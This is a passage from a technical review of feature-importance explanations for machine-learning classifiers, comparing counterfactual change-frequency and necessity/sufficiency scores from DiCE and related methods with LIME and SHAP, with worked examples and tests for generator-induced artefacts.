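With the training data as background, SHAP comes within 0.01 of the exact Shapley values. The median background is much less reliable. It replaces an absent feature with 0.5, and when $x_2$ drops to 0.5 the total is exactly 0.5, which still counts as class 1, so $x_2$ scores 0. If the median had been even slightly lower, both features would have scored 0.5.

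Mothilal and Tan associate LIME and SHAP with sufficiency and counterfactuals with necessity. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, support the first association by proving that the quantity SHAP calculates for each set of features is that set's sufficiency. But the second bracket in each formula above is the feature's necessity, 0.889 or 0.5, so necessity has half the weight in SHAP's score in this example. The relation that Bertossi and colleagues proved between COUNTER and SHAP gives necessity a weight of one divided by the number of features, which falls to 5% with 20 features.

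### Why both features scored almost 1

The necessities of the two features differ by 0.389, while their DiCE scores differ by 0.008. Every valid counterfactual changes at least one feature, so if all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, the frequencies with which it changed each feature add up to 1 plus the share of counterfactuals that changed both. That share is about 94%, averaged over set sizes as in the paper, although a large enough change to either feature alone would have sufficed.

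A count does not record which of the changes a counterfactual needed, or how large they were. Here are three valid counterfactuals for the same factual:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Total with $x_1$ back at 1 | Total with $x_2$ back at 1 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.365 | 0.545 | 0.370 | $x_1$ |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.480 | 0.370 | either one |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.510 | 0.528 | both |

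All three add the same amount to the count, even though $x_2$ moved by only 0.05 in the first and did not contribute to the change of class. Even in the third, the pair is not a cause in Halpern's sense, because a larger change to $x_1$ alone would also have changed the output.

How much the generator's habits matter can be calculated too. Suppose a generator draws new values uniformly and keeps the valid results. Its change frequencies then depend on how often it alters both features at once:

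| What the generator alters | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, each equally often | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| $x_1$ alone, $x_2$ alone or both, equally often | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Always both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every row uses the same model and factual. Only the scores in the first row preserve the ratio of the two necessities, and DiCE's scores are close to those in the last row.

Change frequency is inspired by necessity but does not estimate it. Mothilal and Tan explain necessity as how *often* the outcome changes when the feature does. Under a looser definition, whether *any* new value of the feature would change the output, both features have a necessity of 1, and 0.975 and 0.967 look accurate. But change frequency does not estimate this looser necessity in general either, because DiCE's loss can reward changing a feature that the model ignores, as with the day of the month earlier.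 Such a feature has a necessity of zero under both definitions.

### Letting only one feature vary

Mothilal and Tan also propose more direct tests. To test necessity, they let the generator change only one feature and record how many of the requested counterfactuals it finds. To test sufficiency, they hold that feature fixed, let the generator change all the others, and record how much its success rate falls. With $k$ counterfactuals requested for each of $N$ inputs:

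$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{found with only }x_j\text{ free}}{kN}$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\text{found with all features free}}{kN}-\frac{\text{found with }x_j\text{ fixed}}{kN}$$

Only distinct, valid counterfactuals count. The first test fixes the main fault of change frequency, because a feature no longer scores just for changing alongside the one that mattered, and a feature the model ignores scores zero.

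But the tests measure whether a search succeeds, and a good search can succeed even when suitable values are rare. In the two-feature model, a search that never fails would find every requested counterfactual whether only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ was free. Both features would then get a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, although the calculated sufficiency of $x_1$ is 0.5.

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, avoid this problem by not searching. They argue that DiCE becomes slow and has trouble finding meaningful counterfactuals when the data have many features. They vary one feature in small steps and record the share of values that change the output, which would give the correct 0.889 and 0.5 in the two-feature model. For sufficiency, they copy the feature's value from a reference input into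 inputs from the other class and count how many switch to the reference's class. This would give 0.49 and 0.09, slightly below $\beta$, because it leaves out inputs already in that class. BoCSoR's restoration step also puts an original value into an input of the other class, so its relevance count is closer to sufficiency than to necessity.

Chowdhury and colleagues applied their scores to models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas, using more than 200 drilled prospects with 35 attributes. The features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were not always more necessary or more sufficient. They propose that in a robust explanation both scores should fall steadily from the first feature to the last. This requirement is too strict, because no ranking can meet it when the two scores order the features oppositely, as they do in the bank-account example.

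### How the top features of LIME and SHAP did

Mothilal and Tan ran the direct tests on the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, for 200 test inputs from each dataset. They used both DiCE and the 2017 search.

On the German credit data, which have 20 features, none of the top three reached a necessity of 50%, and many scores were below 30%. When the generator could change all the features outside the top three, it almost always succeeded. This compares 17 features with one, so it is weak evidence about whether the ranking was wrong. Letting all of the top three vary together raised their necessity, but it remained below 100% when more than one counterfactual was requested. It would have been fairer to compare the top three with three lower-ranked features.

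LendingClub has one dominant feature, the grade the company gives each loan. LIME ranked it first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing only LIME's top feature almost always produced a counterfactual when just one was required. The success rate fell quickly when more were required, and beyond four, changing the features outside the top three succeeded more often.

Part of that fall occurs because categorical features have a limited number of values. The grade has seven levels, so a loan can move to at most six others, and a request for eight distinct counterfactuals can yield at most six (75%). For a feature with two categories, the limit is one in eight. The test with one counterfactual therefore better indicates how necessary a categorical feature is.

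Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, except for LIME's second-ranked feature on the census data, which was usually the person's education. However, the top features often could not change the prediction on their own.

Sufficiency was close to zero on the census and German data because the generator could find almost every counterfactual requested with any of the top three features fixed. On LendingClub, fixing the top feature made a difference, but its sufficiency was still below 20% with DiCE. The 2017 search gave higher figures there because it was poor at finding several distinct counterfactuals with the feature fixed, and the formula counts failures to find them as sufficiency.

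Mothilal and Tan conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The conclusion about sufficiency holds only if a sufficient value must preserve the classification for every combination of the other features. A feature whose value did so for 99% of combinations would still score zero if the generator found all its counterfactuals among the remaining 1%. The near-zero results show that exceptions exist, which is unsurprising when seven or 19 other features can change.

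For the hospital-admission model, SHAP's top three features followed the expected order of necessity. With LIME, however, changing only the third feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only the first or second. Mothilal and Tan traced this to the Emergency Severity Index, a level of urgency that a nurse assigns on arrival. LIME ranked it third for about 26% of patients. Change frequency put it in the top ten of 222 features for more than 60% of patients, so both change frequency and the direct test suggest that LIME may have ranked it too low.

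The size of the gap is less certain. Of the 222 features, 200 record whether a patient has a particular complaint, and changing a yes-or-no feature alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual. Changing the severity index can produce several, so the index had an advantage when LIME's first feature was a complaint and the test required more than one counterfactual. Sufficiency was again about zero, because the generator found 100% of the counterfactuals when one was requested and 68% when eight were, whether or not a top feature was fixed.

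Later results support these findings about the limits of LIME and SHAP. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) evaluates common explanation methods using its own definitions of necessity and sufficiency, and finds that many do not reliably identify either necessary or sufficient features.

Two papers have put the direct tests to other uses. *An Interventional Approach to Real-Time Disaster Assessment via Causal Attribution* (2025) describes a tool that shows the 20 most necessary features behind a prediction for a US county. It uses the 2021 definition of necessity, but says the tool counts valid counterfactuals generated "by keeping the features fixed". If "the features" means the feature being tested, the tool measures the opposite of what it displays. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) applies similar tests to the explanations that language models give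 for their own answers. It removes or masks input features and checks whether those a model cited affect its output more than those it left out.

### One quantity, two names

Two other papers from 2021 start from Judea Pearl's definitions of necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. His *probability of necessity* is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. His *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

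Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, turned these into scores in a system called LEWIS. In one of their examples, the lender refuses Maeve a loan, and the loan's purpose gets a sufficiency score of 28%, meaning she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture. Mothilal and Tan would call this kind of score the *necessity* of her original purpose. The names differ because Galhotra and colleagues always describe what would lead to approval, while Mothilal and Tan describe what kept the original decision from changing.

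| Question about a refused applicant | Mothilal and Tan | Galhotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Would a new value of this feature get her approved? | Necessity of the old value | Sufficiency of the new value |
| Would her value of this feature get other people refused? | Sufficiency of her value | Necessity of the other people's value |

Amgoud and Cooper also use "sufficient" for a new value that would change the decision, and use "necessary" only for existing values whose absence would change it. Before comparing necessity scores from different papers, readers should check which outcome each score refers to.

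LEWIS's scores have the same names but measure something different, because LEWIS allows features to affect each other. The user supplies a diagram of which features influence which, so a change to one feature also changes the features it influences. Galhotra and colleagues tested this on artificial credit data in which age and sex affected the credit score only through savings and account status. SHAP scored age and sex near zero, while LEWIS scored them close to the true values. Both results are defensible, because SHAP describes what the model calculates from its inputs, while LEWIS describes what would happen to people if their age were different. The LEWIS result is more useful for an audit of indirect discrimination.

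The accuracy of LEWIS's scores depends on the accuracy of the diagram. The diagram alone gives upper and lower limits for the scores. An exact score also requires monotonicity, meaning that a higher value of the feature never turns an approval into a refusal. On the artificial data, LEWIS's scores were within 5% of the true values when the measured rate of monotonicity violations was below 0.25.

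On the German credit data, LEWIS gave credit history and checking account status nearly perfect sufficiency scores, while necessity scores were low. Galhotra and colleagues explain that several features usually support an approval, so losing one rarely reverses it. In the 2021 direct tests, the top features on the same data had low necessity. The two studies used different models, and LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values, but the contrast between their results also suggests a problem with averaging over both classes. The average would hide the difference between the classes if one improvement can often reverse a refusal but one setback can rarely reverse an approval.

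### Change frequency as recall

Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity with ordinary conditional probabilities. A factor's sufficiency is the probability of the outcome when the factor is present, and its necessity is the probability that the factor is present when the outcome occurs. They compare these to *precision* and *recall*, the standard measures of how well one thing predicts another.

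Under this definition, change frequency is a probability of necessity. Take "feature $j$ has a new value" as the factor and "the class changed" as the outcome:

$$f_j=\Pr(\text{feature }j\text{ changed}\mid\text{the class changed})$$

Watson and colleagues calculate their probabilities over a stated population of inputs, which they call the context. For change frequency, the context is whatever the generator produces. A generator that alters a feature in every candidate gives that feature a recall of 1, even if the model ignores it. The matching precision would reveal this, but calculating it requires failed candidates as well as successful ones, such as the failed candidates CID generates.

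Watson and colleagues' method, LENS, searches for the smallest sets of features whose sufficiency passes a threshold. On the German credit data and a collection of emails, these sets were more sufficient than SHAP's top features at every size. LENS had an advantage in this test because it selects sets for their sufficiency. Watson and colleagues also compared LENS with DiCE on 50 people from the census data. LENS found less demanding changes for the great majority of them, and DiCE found no minimal set of changes that LENS had missed.

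Unlike a count, LENS reports which features have to change together, such as age and occupation. However, it examines every subset of the features, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge is often impractical.

### Requiring both at once

Because necessity and sufficiency can differ, some recent work combines them. Pearl's *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. LEWIS and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) both include a score of this kind. In the 2026 paper's example of a man called Bob, bad credit has a necessity of 0.90 and gender has a necessity of zero. The paper describes these scores as only partly in line with intuition, so it also considers sufficiency.

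*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends the combined probability from single features to regions of inputs. For a region $A$ and a set of outputs $B$, the method multiplies the share of inputs inside $A$ whose output is in $B$ by the share of inputs outside $A$ whose output is not in $B$. It then looks for regions where this product is high.

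In the two-feature model, every input with an output of 1 lies in the region where $x_1$ is at least 0.889, so the second share is 1. Only a quarter of the inputs in this region get that output, because $x_2$ also has to be high enough. The region scores 0.25, which correctly reflects that a high $x_1$ is necessary for this output but far from sufficient. The corresponding region for $x_2$ starts at 0.5 and scores 0.056. The scores clearly separate the two features, and the regions show the value at which each feature starts to matter.

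## How the scores compare with LIME and SHAP

Researchers who propose a counterfactual-based score often compare its rankings with those of LIME and SHAP. Since nobody knows the true ranking for the models being explained, it is not obvious what a match or mismatch proves.

### The 2021 comparison

Mothilal and Tan made the first large comparison. They drew 200 test inputs from each of three income and credit datasets and used DiCE and the 2017 search to generate sets of one to eight counterfactuals for each input. For each method, they calculated how often each feature changed, averaged over the inputs. They also averaged the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, then calculated the correlations between the averages.

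All four methods agreed well on LendingClub, mainly because they all gave the loan grade a high score. One dominant feature can produce a high correlation even when two methods disagree about every other feature. For example, if both methods gave the grade 0.9 and their scores for the other seven features were random values between 0 and 0.1, the correlation would be about 0.99.

On the census data, LIME and SHAP agreed closely with each other, but the counterfactual scores agreed less with them as the sets of counterfactuals grew. For example, LIME ranked weekly hours sixth on average. With four counterfactuals per person, the 2017 search changed hours almost as often as the top three features, and DiCE changed hours nearly twice as often as sex, which LIME ranked fourth.

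The German credit data, with 20 features, produced the largest differences of the three datasets. DiCE's correlation with LIME and SHAP stayed below 0.25 for every set size and could turn negative as the sets grew. For 98% of the inputs, DiCE's top two features were the number of loans a person already had at the bank and the number of people they had to support. LIME ranked these two 13th and 18th. The 2017 search ranked the credit amount first, while LIME ranked it 16th.

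Ranking the same features highest for nearly everyone doesn't necessarily mean that a method's scores are wrong. LIME's top feature on LendingClub was nearly always the loan grade, and the direct necessity test showed that changing the grade alone could usually change the prediction. DiCE's top two features on the German data were also the same for nearly everyone, but the test covered only the top three features of LIME and SHAP, so it remains unclear whether DiCE's top two could change a decision by themselves.

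Averages can also hide differences between individual inputs. When Mothilal and Tan compared ranks input by input, LIME and DiCE differed significantly on every census feature, and SHAP and DiCE differed on all but marital status. Even LIME and SHAP ranked many features differently. LIME placed marital status and sex higher, while SHAP placed type of employer, race and occupation higher. They used a paired t-test, which only checks whether the average difference in rank is zero. If SHAP ranked marital status two places higher than DiCE did for half the people and two places lower for the other half, the test would find no difference.

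### Why larger sets agree less

For the refused applicant in the opening loan example, LIME would recover the lender's own weights. The next table gives the absolute values of these weights per median absolute deviation, under the first scaling. It compares them with the change frequencies from her nearest counterfactual, which changes only her income, and from all four counterfactuals in that example.

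| Feature | LIME weight | Nearest counterfactual only | All four counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time in the job | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Debt | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores correlate perfectly with LIME's when there is one counterfactual. With four, the features have equal counts, which no longer reflect income's larger weight. This happens because the search finds the most efficient change first and then has to use less efficient ones to make the other counterfactuals different.

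This effect is stronger in datasets with more features because there are more ways to avoid changing the top-ranked ones. On the German data, the generator could almost always find counterfactuals without changing the top three features, so a search that rewards variety can fill a set of eight counterfactuals with changes to features that LIME and SHAP rank low.

The 2017 search has no diversity term, so each run looks for a nearby counterfactual. Nearby counterfactuals tend to change features with large effects, which LIME and SHAP also rank highly. On the German data, the scores from this search correlated moderately with those of LIME and SHAP, and less with DiCE's. Mothilal and Tan conclude that agreement is better without a diversity term. This is plausible, but their experiment did not isolate the term. When they varied its weight in DiCE between 0.25 and 1, the scores correlated above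 0.96 with each other on every dataset. Running DiCE with the weight set to zero would have shown whether the diversity term or some other difference between the two searches was responsible.

The Alzheimer's study *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* is consistent with this explanation. It used 199 features (145 brain-region volumes and 54 genetic variants), and the features that changed most often in the counterfactuals were largely those that SHAP ranked highly. The researchers judged this by comparing charts, but the result suggests that having many features need not lower agreement with SHAP when the score uses single counterfactuals instead of diverse sets.

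### Hospital admissions

Mothilal and Tan repeated the comparison on the hospital-admission model, which has 222 features: 200 complaints, 9 demographic features and 13 from triage (the nurse's assessment on arrival). They ranked the features by importance and averaged the ranks within each group, so a larger average means lower importance.

DiCE gave the demographic and triage features average ranks below 80, ahead of the complaints. LIME ranked both groups as less important than DiCE did. SHAP agreed with DiCE on the demographic features but ranked the complaints as much less important than the other two methods did. The correlation between LIME and SHAP scores was almost zero, as was the correlation between DiCE and SHAP scores for sets of six and eight counterfactuals. An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the network relies mainly on medical complaints, while one who used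 DiCE or SHAP would have reason to ask why demographic features rank so high.

Mothilal and Tan link the gap between LIME and SHAP to the known instability of these methods on complex models with many features. Much of the gap may come from how they ran SHAP. To save time, they had it replace features it treated as absent with the median value in the data. For a complaint that fewer than half of patients have, the median is "no". If a patient doesn't have the complaint, SHAP replaces "no" with "no", the output stays the same, and the complaint scores zero. LIME and DiCE can both switch the complaint on and measure the effect. This would explain why SHAP gives many complaints near-zero scores, and why DiCE agrees more with LIME than with SHAP on this dataset.

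Mothilal and Tan gave tied features the largest rank number in the tie, which exaggerates the difference. If 180 of the 222 features scored zero, each would get rank 222, whereas averaging the tied positions would give each rank 132.5.

DiCE found all eight requested counterfactuals for only 53 of the 200 patients, so the counterfactual scores for large sets are based partly on incomplete sets.

Mothilal and Tan cite, as an outside reference, a smaller model by the team that created the hospital dataset. The team kept 5 of the 9 demographic features, 6 of the 13 triage features and only 8 of the 200 complaints. This is weaker support for DiCE's ranking than it appears, because the smaller model uses XGBoost, and two models can rely on different features even when their predictions are the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction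 for the same input, across 20 datasets. The two models' top three features differed in 76.8% of the pairs.

### Four generators beside SHAP

*Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with DiCE's random, genetic and KD-tree generators and with Alibi-CFRL, which uses reinforcement learning. The researchers trained XGBoost models on the census and German data. They took the input closest to the average and the one farthest from it in each dataset, and requested five counterfactuals from each generator.

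They conclude that the features SHAP ranks highest are mostly not the ones that counterfactuals change. For both census inputs, SHAP found that weekly hours pushed the prediction most strongly towards a high income and education pushed it most strongly towards a low one. For the central person, the KD-tree generator found no counterfactuals, and the other three returned 15. Of these, 14 changed capital gains, four changed hours and two changed education. (The remaining one is printed as an unchanged copy of the original.)

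The outlying person's counterfactuals support the conclusion less well. Fifteen of the 20 changed weekly hours, and two of those changed nothing else. The generators also differed. For the central applicant in the German data, SHAP ranked credit history as the main reason for refusal. None of Alibi-CFRL's five counterfactuals changed it, but four of the genetic generator's five did.

Some of the mismatch for the central census person may come from comparing scores while ignoring their direction. The counterfactuals raised his capital gains, so the model had presumably predicted a low income. His working hours already pushed the prediction upwards, so the search was less likely to change them. A feature can have a large SHAP score because it counts against the decision, and Mothilal and Tan's use of absolute values has the same problem.

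Holding features fixed adds to the mismatch. Yuan and colleagues kept the purpose of the German loans fixed, although it had the largest SHAP score in the other direction for the central applicant. They also fixed the number of people the applicant had to support, so their results cannot show whether DiCE's surprising result from 2021 would have recurred.

### Large weights that do not affect the decision

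Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed three scoring rules to show that a feature's weight can be a poor indicator of its effect on a decision. Each rule uses three features, $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, all with an original value of 1 and a default of 0. The decision is positive if the score is at least 1. The last column shows how often each feature changes in a set that contains each smallest decision-reversing change once.

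| Scoring rule | SHAP for the score | SHAP for the decision | Smallest changes that reverse the decision | Change frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$ | 6, 6, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ and $A_2$ together | 1, 1, 0 |
| $A_1A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$ or $A_2$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| $(A_1+A_2)(1-A_3)-A_1A_2(2-3A_3)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | $A_1$, $A_2$ or $A_3$ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

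Under the first rule, $A_3$ has the largest SHAP score but can never affect the decision. It adds to the rule's score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is already enough for a positive decision. Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the rule's score corrects this. But the three rules then get identical SHAP scores, even though reversing the decision takes two changes under the first rule and only one under the other two. Under the third rule, changing $A_3$ alone reverses the decision, but $A_3$ scores zero because its positive and negative effects cancel out in the average.

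Change frequency distinguishes all three rules, but here it is computed from a complete list of the smallest changes, which few generators provide. Even a complete list can give an odd ranking. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also trained a model on real LendingClub data and simulated a lender that refused applicants with a default probability above 23%. For one refused applicant they found six smallest sets of changes, where a change means replacing a feature with its average value. Changing the loan amount alone was enough to reverse the refusal, so it appeared in only one set. Changing income alone was not enough, but income appeared in the other five sets, each time with different other features. Counting how often each feature appears would give income a score of 0.83 and the loan amount 0.17. SHAP, applied to the decision, ranked the loan amount first, which seems a better description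 of this case.

The result also depends on what replaces the original value. The applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than approved applicants with similar characteristics. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues used values predicted from those similar applicants, the loan amount no longer appeared in the explanations of any of the four refusals they examined, and low income became the main reason.

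### When the two scores are equal

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that a version of SHAP and a version of change frequency are the same under certain conditions. Their version of SHAP replaces absent features with values from the counterfactuals instead of values from the training data. It also uses the classifier's decision, $F$, instead of its probability. With $F=1$ for the original class, the payoff for a set of features $S$ is

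$$v(S)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F\bigl(x_S,\,c_{i,\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here the features in $S$ have their original values and the rest have the values from counterfactual $c_i$. On the other side, they change the count so that each counterfactual distributes a total of 1 among the features it changes. If $c_i$ changes $m_i$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\hat\Psi_j=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\mathbf{1}[c_{ij}\neq x_j]}{m_i}$$

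The theorem states that the two scores are equal if every counterfactual is *maximally sparse*, meaning that restoring any of its changed features brings back the original class. This is the same as the irreducibility that Meulemeester and colleagues require for CounterShapley. The scores are equal in this case because, when we restore a counterfactual's features in random order, the original class returns as soon as we restore the first changed feature. Each of the $m_i$ changed features is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/m_i$.

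When a counterfactual contains unnecessary changes, the scores differ. In the paper's example, a counterfactual changes five features. The new class requires the first change together with either the second or both the third and fourth, and the fifth has no effect. (The printed formula gives this as the condition for keeping the original class, which contradicts the paper's description, but the Shapley values are the same either way.)

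| Feature changed | Modified SHAP | Modified count |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.20 |

Removing the unnecessary changes leaves either the first and second features, with scores of 0.5 each, or the first, third and fourth, with scores of 1/3 each. The two methods then agree, but each reduced counterfactual omits one of the two routes, so SHAP no longer shows that the first feature is needed in both.

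Albini and colleagues measured how much each modification matters, using XGBoost models on three credit and income datasets. They took the 100 nearest data points of the other class as counterfactuals and compared rankings for 1,000 inputs using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. Dividing by the number of changes hardly affected the count's ranking, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between the old and new rankings. Removing unnecessary changes affected it greatly, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.77. The same step gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.84 for SHAP. The lowest figures for the count are probably due in part to the choice of counterfactuals, because real records usually differ from the input being explained in many features at once.

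The theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice. People usually run SHAP on a predicted probability and take the replacement values from training data. Most generators can also return counterfactuals with unnecessary changes, and DiCE's sparsity step removes only some of those changes.

Changing the background values alone can reverse SHAP's ranking. The refused LendingClub applicant's six sets of changes are all irreducible, so the theorem applies to them. With these counterfactuals as the background, SHAP would give income 0.39 and the loan amount 0.17. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues applied SHAP to the same decision with average values as the background, the loan amount came first. The theorem guarantees that both methods summarise the same counterfactuals in the same way, but not that those counterfactuals are the right ones to summarise.

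### What agreement and disagreement can prove

Researchers call such differences between explanation methods the *disagreement problem*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier study of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, which found median rank correlations below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods explain the same output and use the same baseline and the same kinds of altered inputs, because otherwise they calculate different quantities and need not agree. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods replace missing features and treat interactions. It shows that correlated features can cause disagreement even about a feature whose effect is purely linear, and it searches for regions of the data where explanations agree.

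Before interpreting a disagreement between methods, one should check how consistent each method is across repeated runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two LIME runs that differed only in their random seed. SHAP can vary much more. In one case in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), no feature ranked in the top three in four or more of the five runs on the same input, so comparing SHAP with a counterfactual score on that input would have been meaningless.

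If the difference is larger than this noise, an analyst can next match the settings to the case in the theorem, where the scores must be equal. This means reducing each counterfactual to the changes it needs, dividing the credit equally, and running SHAP on the decision with the same counterfactuals as the background. Any remaining difference is an approximation error or a bug. If the scores differed before the reduction but match after it, the original count credited changes that were not needed.

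Agreement between methods also has to be compared with what chance would produce. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, found that SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The data have 12 features, so two random lists would share about two. An overlap of four is some evidence that both methods detect the same pattern in the model, but one or two is no better than chance. Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. LIME, Kernel SHAP and DiCE's random generator can all create combinations of values that no real person has, and a model may behave strangely on such inputs.

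Specific claims about a decision are easier to settle than rankings, because anyone with access to the model can test them. In *Gallstone disease classification using SLOA-optimized CatBoost classifier with explainable AI* (2026), both SHAP and LIME ranked vitamin D and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as the top two features. For one misclassified patient, all five DiCE counterfactuals changed the vitamin D level and none changed the C-reactive protein level. If they changed nothing else, each proves that a different vitamin D level would have reversed the classification. They do not prove that C-reactive protein was irrelevant. Testing that would require varying only C-reactive protein across its whole range.

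## Testing whether a score comes from the model or from the generator

An analyst can test a score by keeping the model fixed, changing one search setting at a time, and recalculating. Any change in the score then comes from the generator. The random seed is a sensible setting to change first, because random variation can otherwise be mistaken for the effect of another setting.

### New random seeds

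The analyst reruns the search on the same input with, say, 20 different seeds and records the average and standard deviation of each feature's score. If the scores vary between runs by as much as the gap between two features, the analyst cannot rank those features from a single run and needs more counterfactuals. For example, suppose the scores of two features vary independently, each with the standard error of 0.14 calculated earlier for ten counterfactuals. A gap of 0.1 between their averages is then twice its standard error only after about 17 runs.

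In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tried 50 seeds for DiCE's random generator and 50 for the random forest it was explaining, using the same 500 people from the census data. The average number of changed features varied more with the generator's seed than with the forest's. When asked for a single counterfactual, this generator changes one feature at first, then more, and returns the first valid result, so which features change depends heavily on luck.

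A score can also be stable and wrong, for instance if the generator changes the same ignored feature with every seed.

### Larger sets and missing counterfactuals

The analyst next recalculates the scores for sets of one, two, four, eight and more counterfactuals. If the generator draws its counterfactuals independently, the scores should settle as the sets grow. With DiCE's gradient search, the diversity term may keep changing the scores, so a ranking that reverses between one counterfactual and eight is not necessarily an error. Averaging over set sizes, as in the 2021 score, hides the reversal, so the analyst should report the scores for each size separately.

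Large requests can also go unfilled. DiCE found at least 96% of the counterfactuals requested on the three income and credit datasets, but Mothilal and Tan report much lower figures for the 200 patients in the hospital data:

| Counterfactuals requested per patient | Valid and distinct | Patients with a complete set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 198 |
| 2 | 92% | 187 |
| 4 | 86% | 134 |
| 6 | 72% | 65 |
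| 8 | 68% | 53 |

With eight counterfactuals requested per patient, the search found about 1,088 of the 1,600. The 53 patients with complete sets supplied 424 of them, so about a quarter of the patients would have 39% of the weight in a pooled score. These patients are unlikely to be typical, because the search probably succeeds more easily for patients who are close to the decision boundary or have many ways to cross it. Other features may matter for the rest.

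To bound the bias, suppose a feature changed in 40% of the counterfactuals found. Its score over all 1,600 would be 0.27 if none of the missing ones changed it and 0.59 if all of them did. More search steps or starting points may find some of the missing counterfactuals. The analyst can also compare patients who have complete sets with the other patients by looking only at each patient's nearest counterfactual, which 198 of the 200 have. If different features change in the two groups, the score for large sets mainly describes the patients with complete sets.

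### A different generator

The analyst then runs a second generator that searches differently, on the same inputs and with the same limits on what may vary. For example, a KD-tree search, which returns real records, is a useful contrast to a random search, which makes up new ones.

Different generators can give very different results. *Evaluating the Explainers* (2022) compared DiCE with CEM, another counterfactual method, on a neural network that predicts whether students will pass an online course. Averaged over 100 students, their feature scores looked quite different, and DiCE's were more like SHAP's than like CEM's. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten counterfactual algorithms gave for one credit applicant, which also vary widely. Hinns and colleagues found that even within the DiCE library, the choice of generator affected the closeness and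 realism of the counterfactuals more than the random generator's seed did.

People often choose a generator for practical reasons. *GLANCE* (2024), which presents a method for summarising counterfactuals across many people, used DiCE's random generator because the genetic one was slow and the KD-tree failed to find low-cost changes. That may be sensible for its purpose, but the choice of generator can also determine which features score highly.

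Both generators should receive identically prepared data, or the comparison will also reflect differences in scaling and encoding. Yuan and colleagues gave every category its own column of zeros and ones partly because one of their four generators, Alibi-CFRL, accepts only this format.

If a feature scores highly with only one generator, the analyst can vary that feature alone across its permitted values and record the model's output. If the predicted class changes, the feature can affect it without changes to other features. If the class never changes, the feature may still matter in combination with others, or the generator may have changed it unnecessarily.

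### The diversity weight

To find out what the diversity term contributes, the analyst reruns the search with several weights, including zero. Mothilal and Tan reported correlations above 0.96 using weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so those correlations do not show the effect of including a diversity term.

DiCE's published loss gives a reason to expect a difference at lower weights. By the earlier calculation for a pair of counterfactuals, changing an ignored feature can lower the loss only if the diversity weight $\lambda_2$ is above 0.125. The limit is even lower in the library's PyTorch code. All three weights are above both limits, so the search could have made such changes in all three versions.

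Correlation can also miss an effect that is similar for every feature. If a higher weight doubled every score, the correlation would still be 1, although the average counterfactual would change twice as many features. The analyst should therefore also compare the scores themselves.

With a diversity weight of zero, the search may return many near-copies, so it should start from different random values for each counterfactual, and the analyst should record how many distinct counterfactuals result. If a feature scores highly only when the weight is positive, changing it may be a real but more distant way to change the prediction, or it may just make the counterfactuals differ from one another.

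### A feature the model ignores

Comparing searches does not reveal an error that they all share. To find such an error, the analyst needs a feature whose correct score is known in advance. The analyst can create one by adding a column to the generator's data and removing it before each input reaches the model. The model cannot use the column, so the column's score should be zero. Retraining the model with a column of random numbers is less reliable, because the model may find accidental patterns in them.

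The extra column should resemble the real features. Shuffling a copy of the income column among the applicants keeps its range and spread but breaks its link with their other features. The test should also include a categorical column, because DiCE's sparsity step restores only continuous features.

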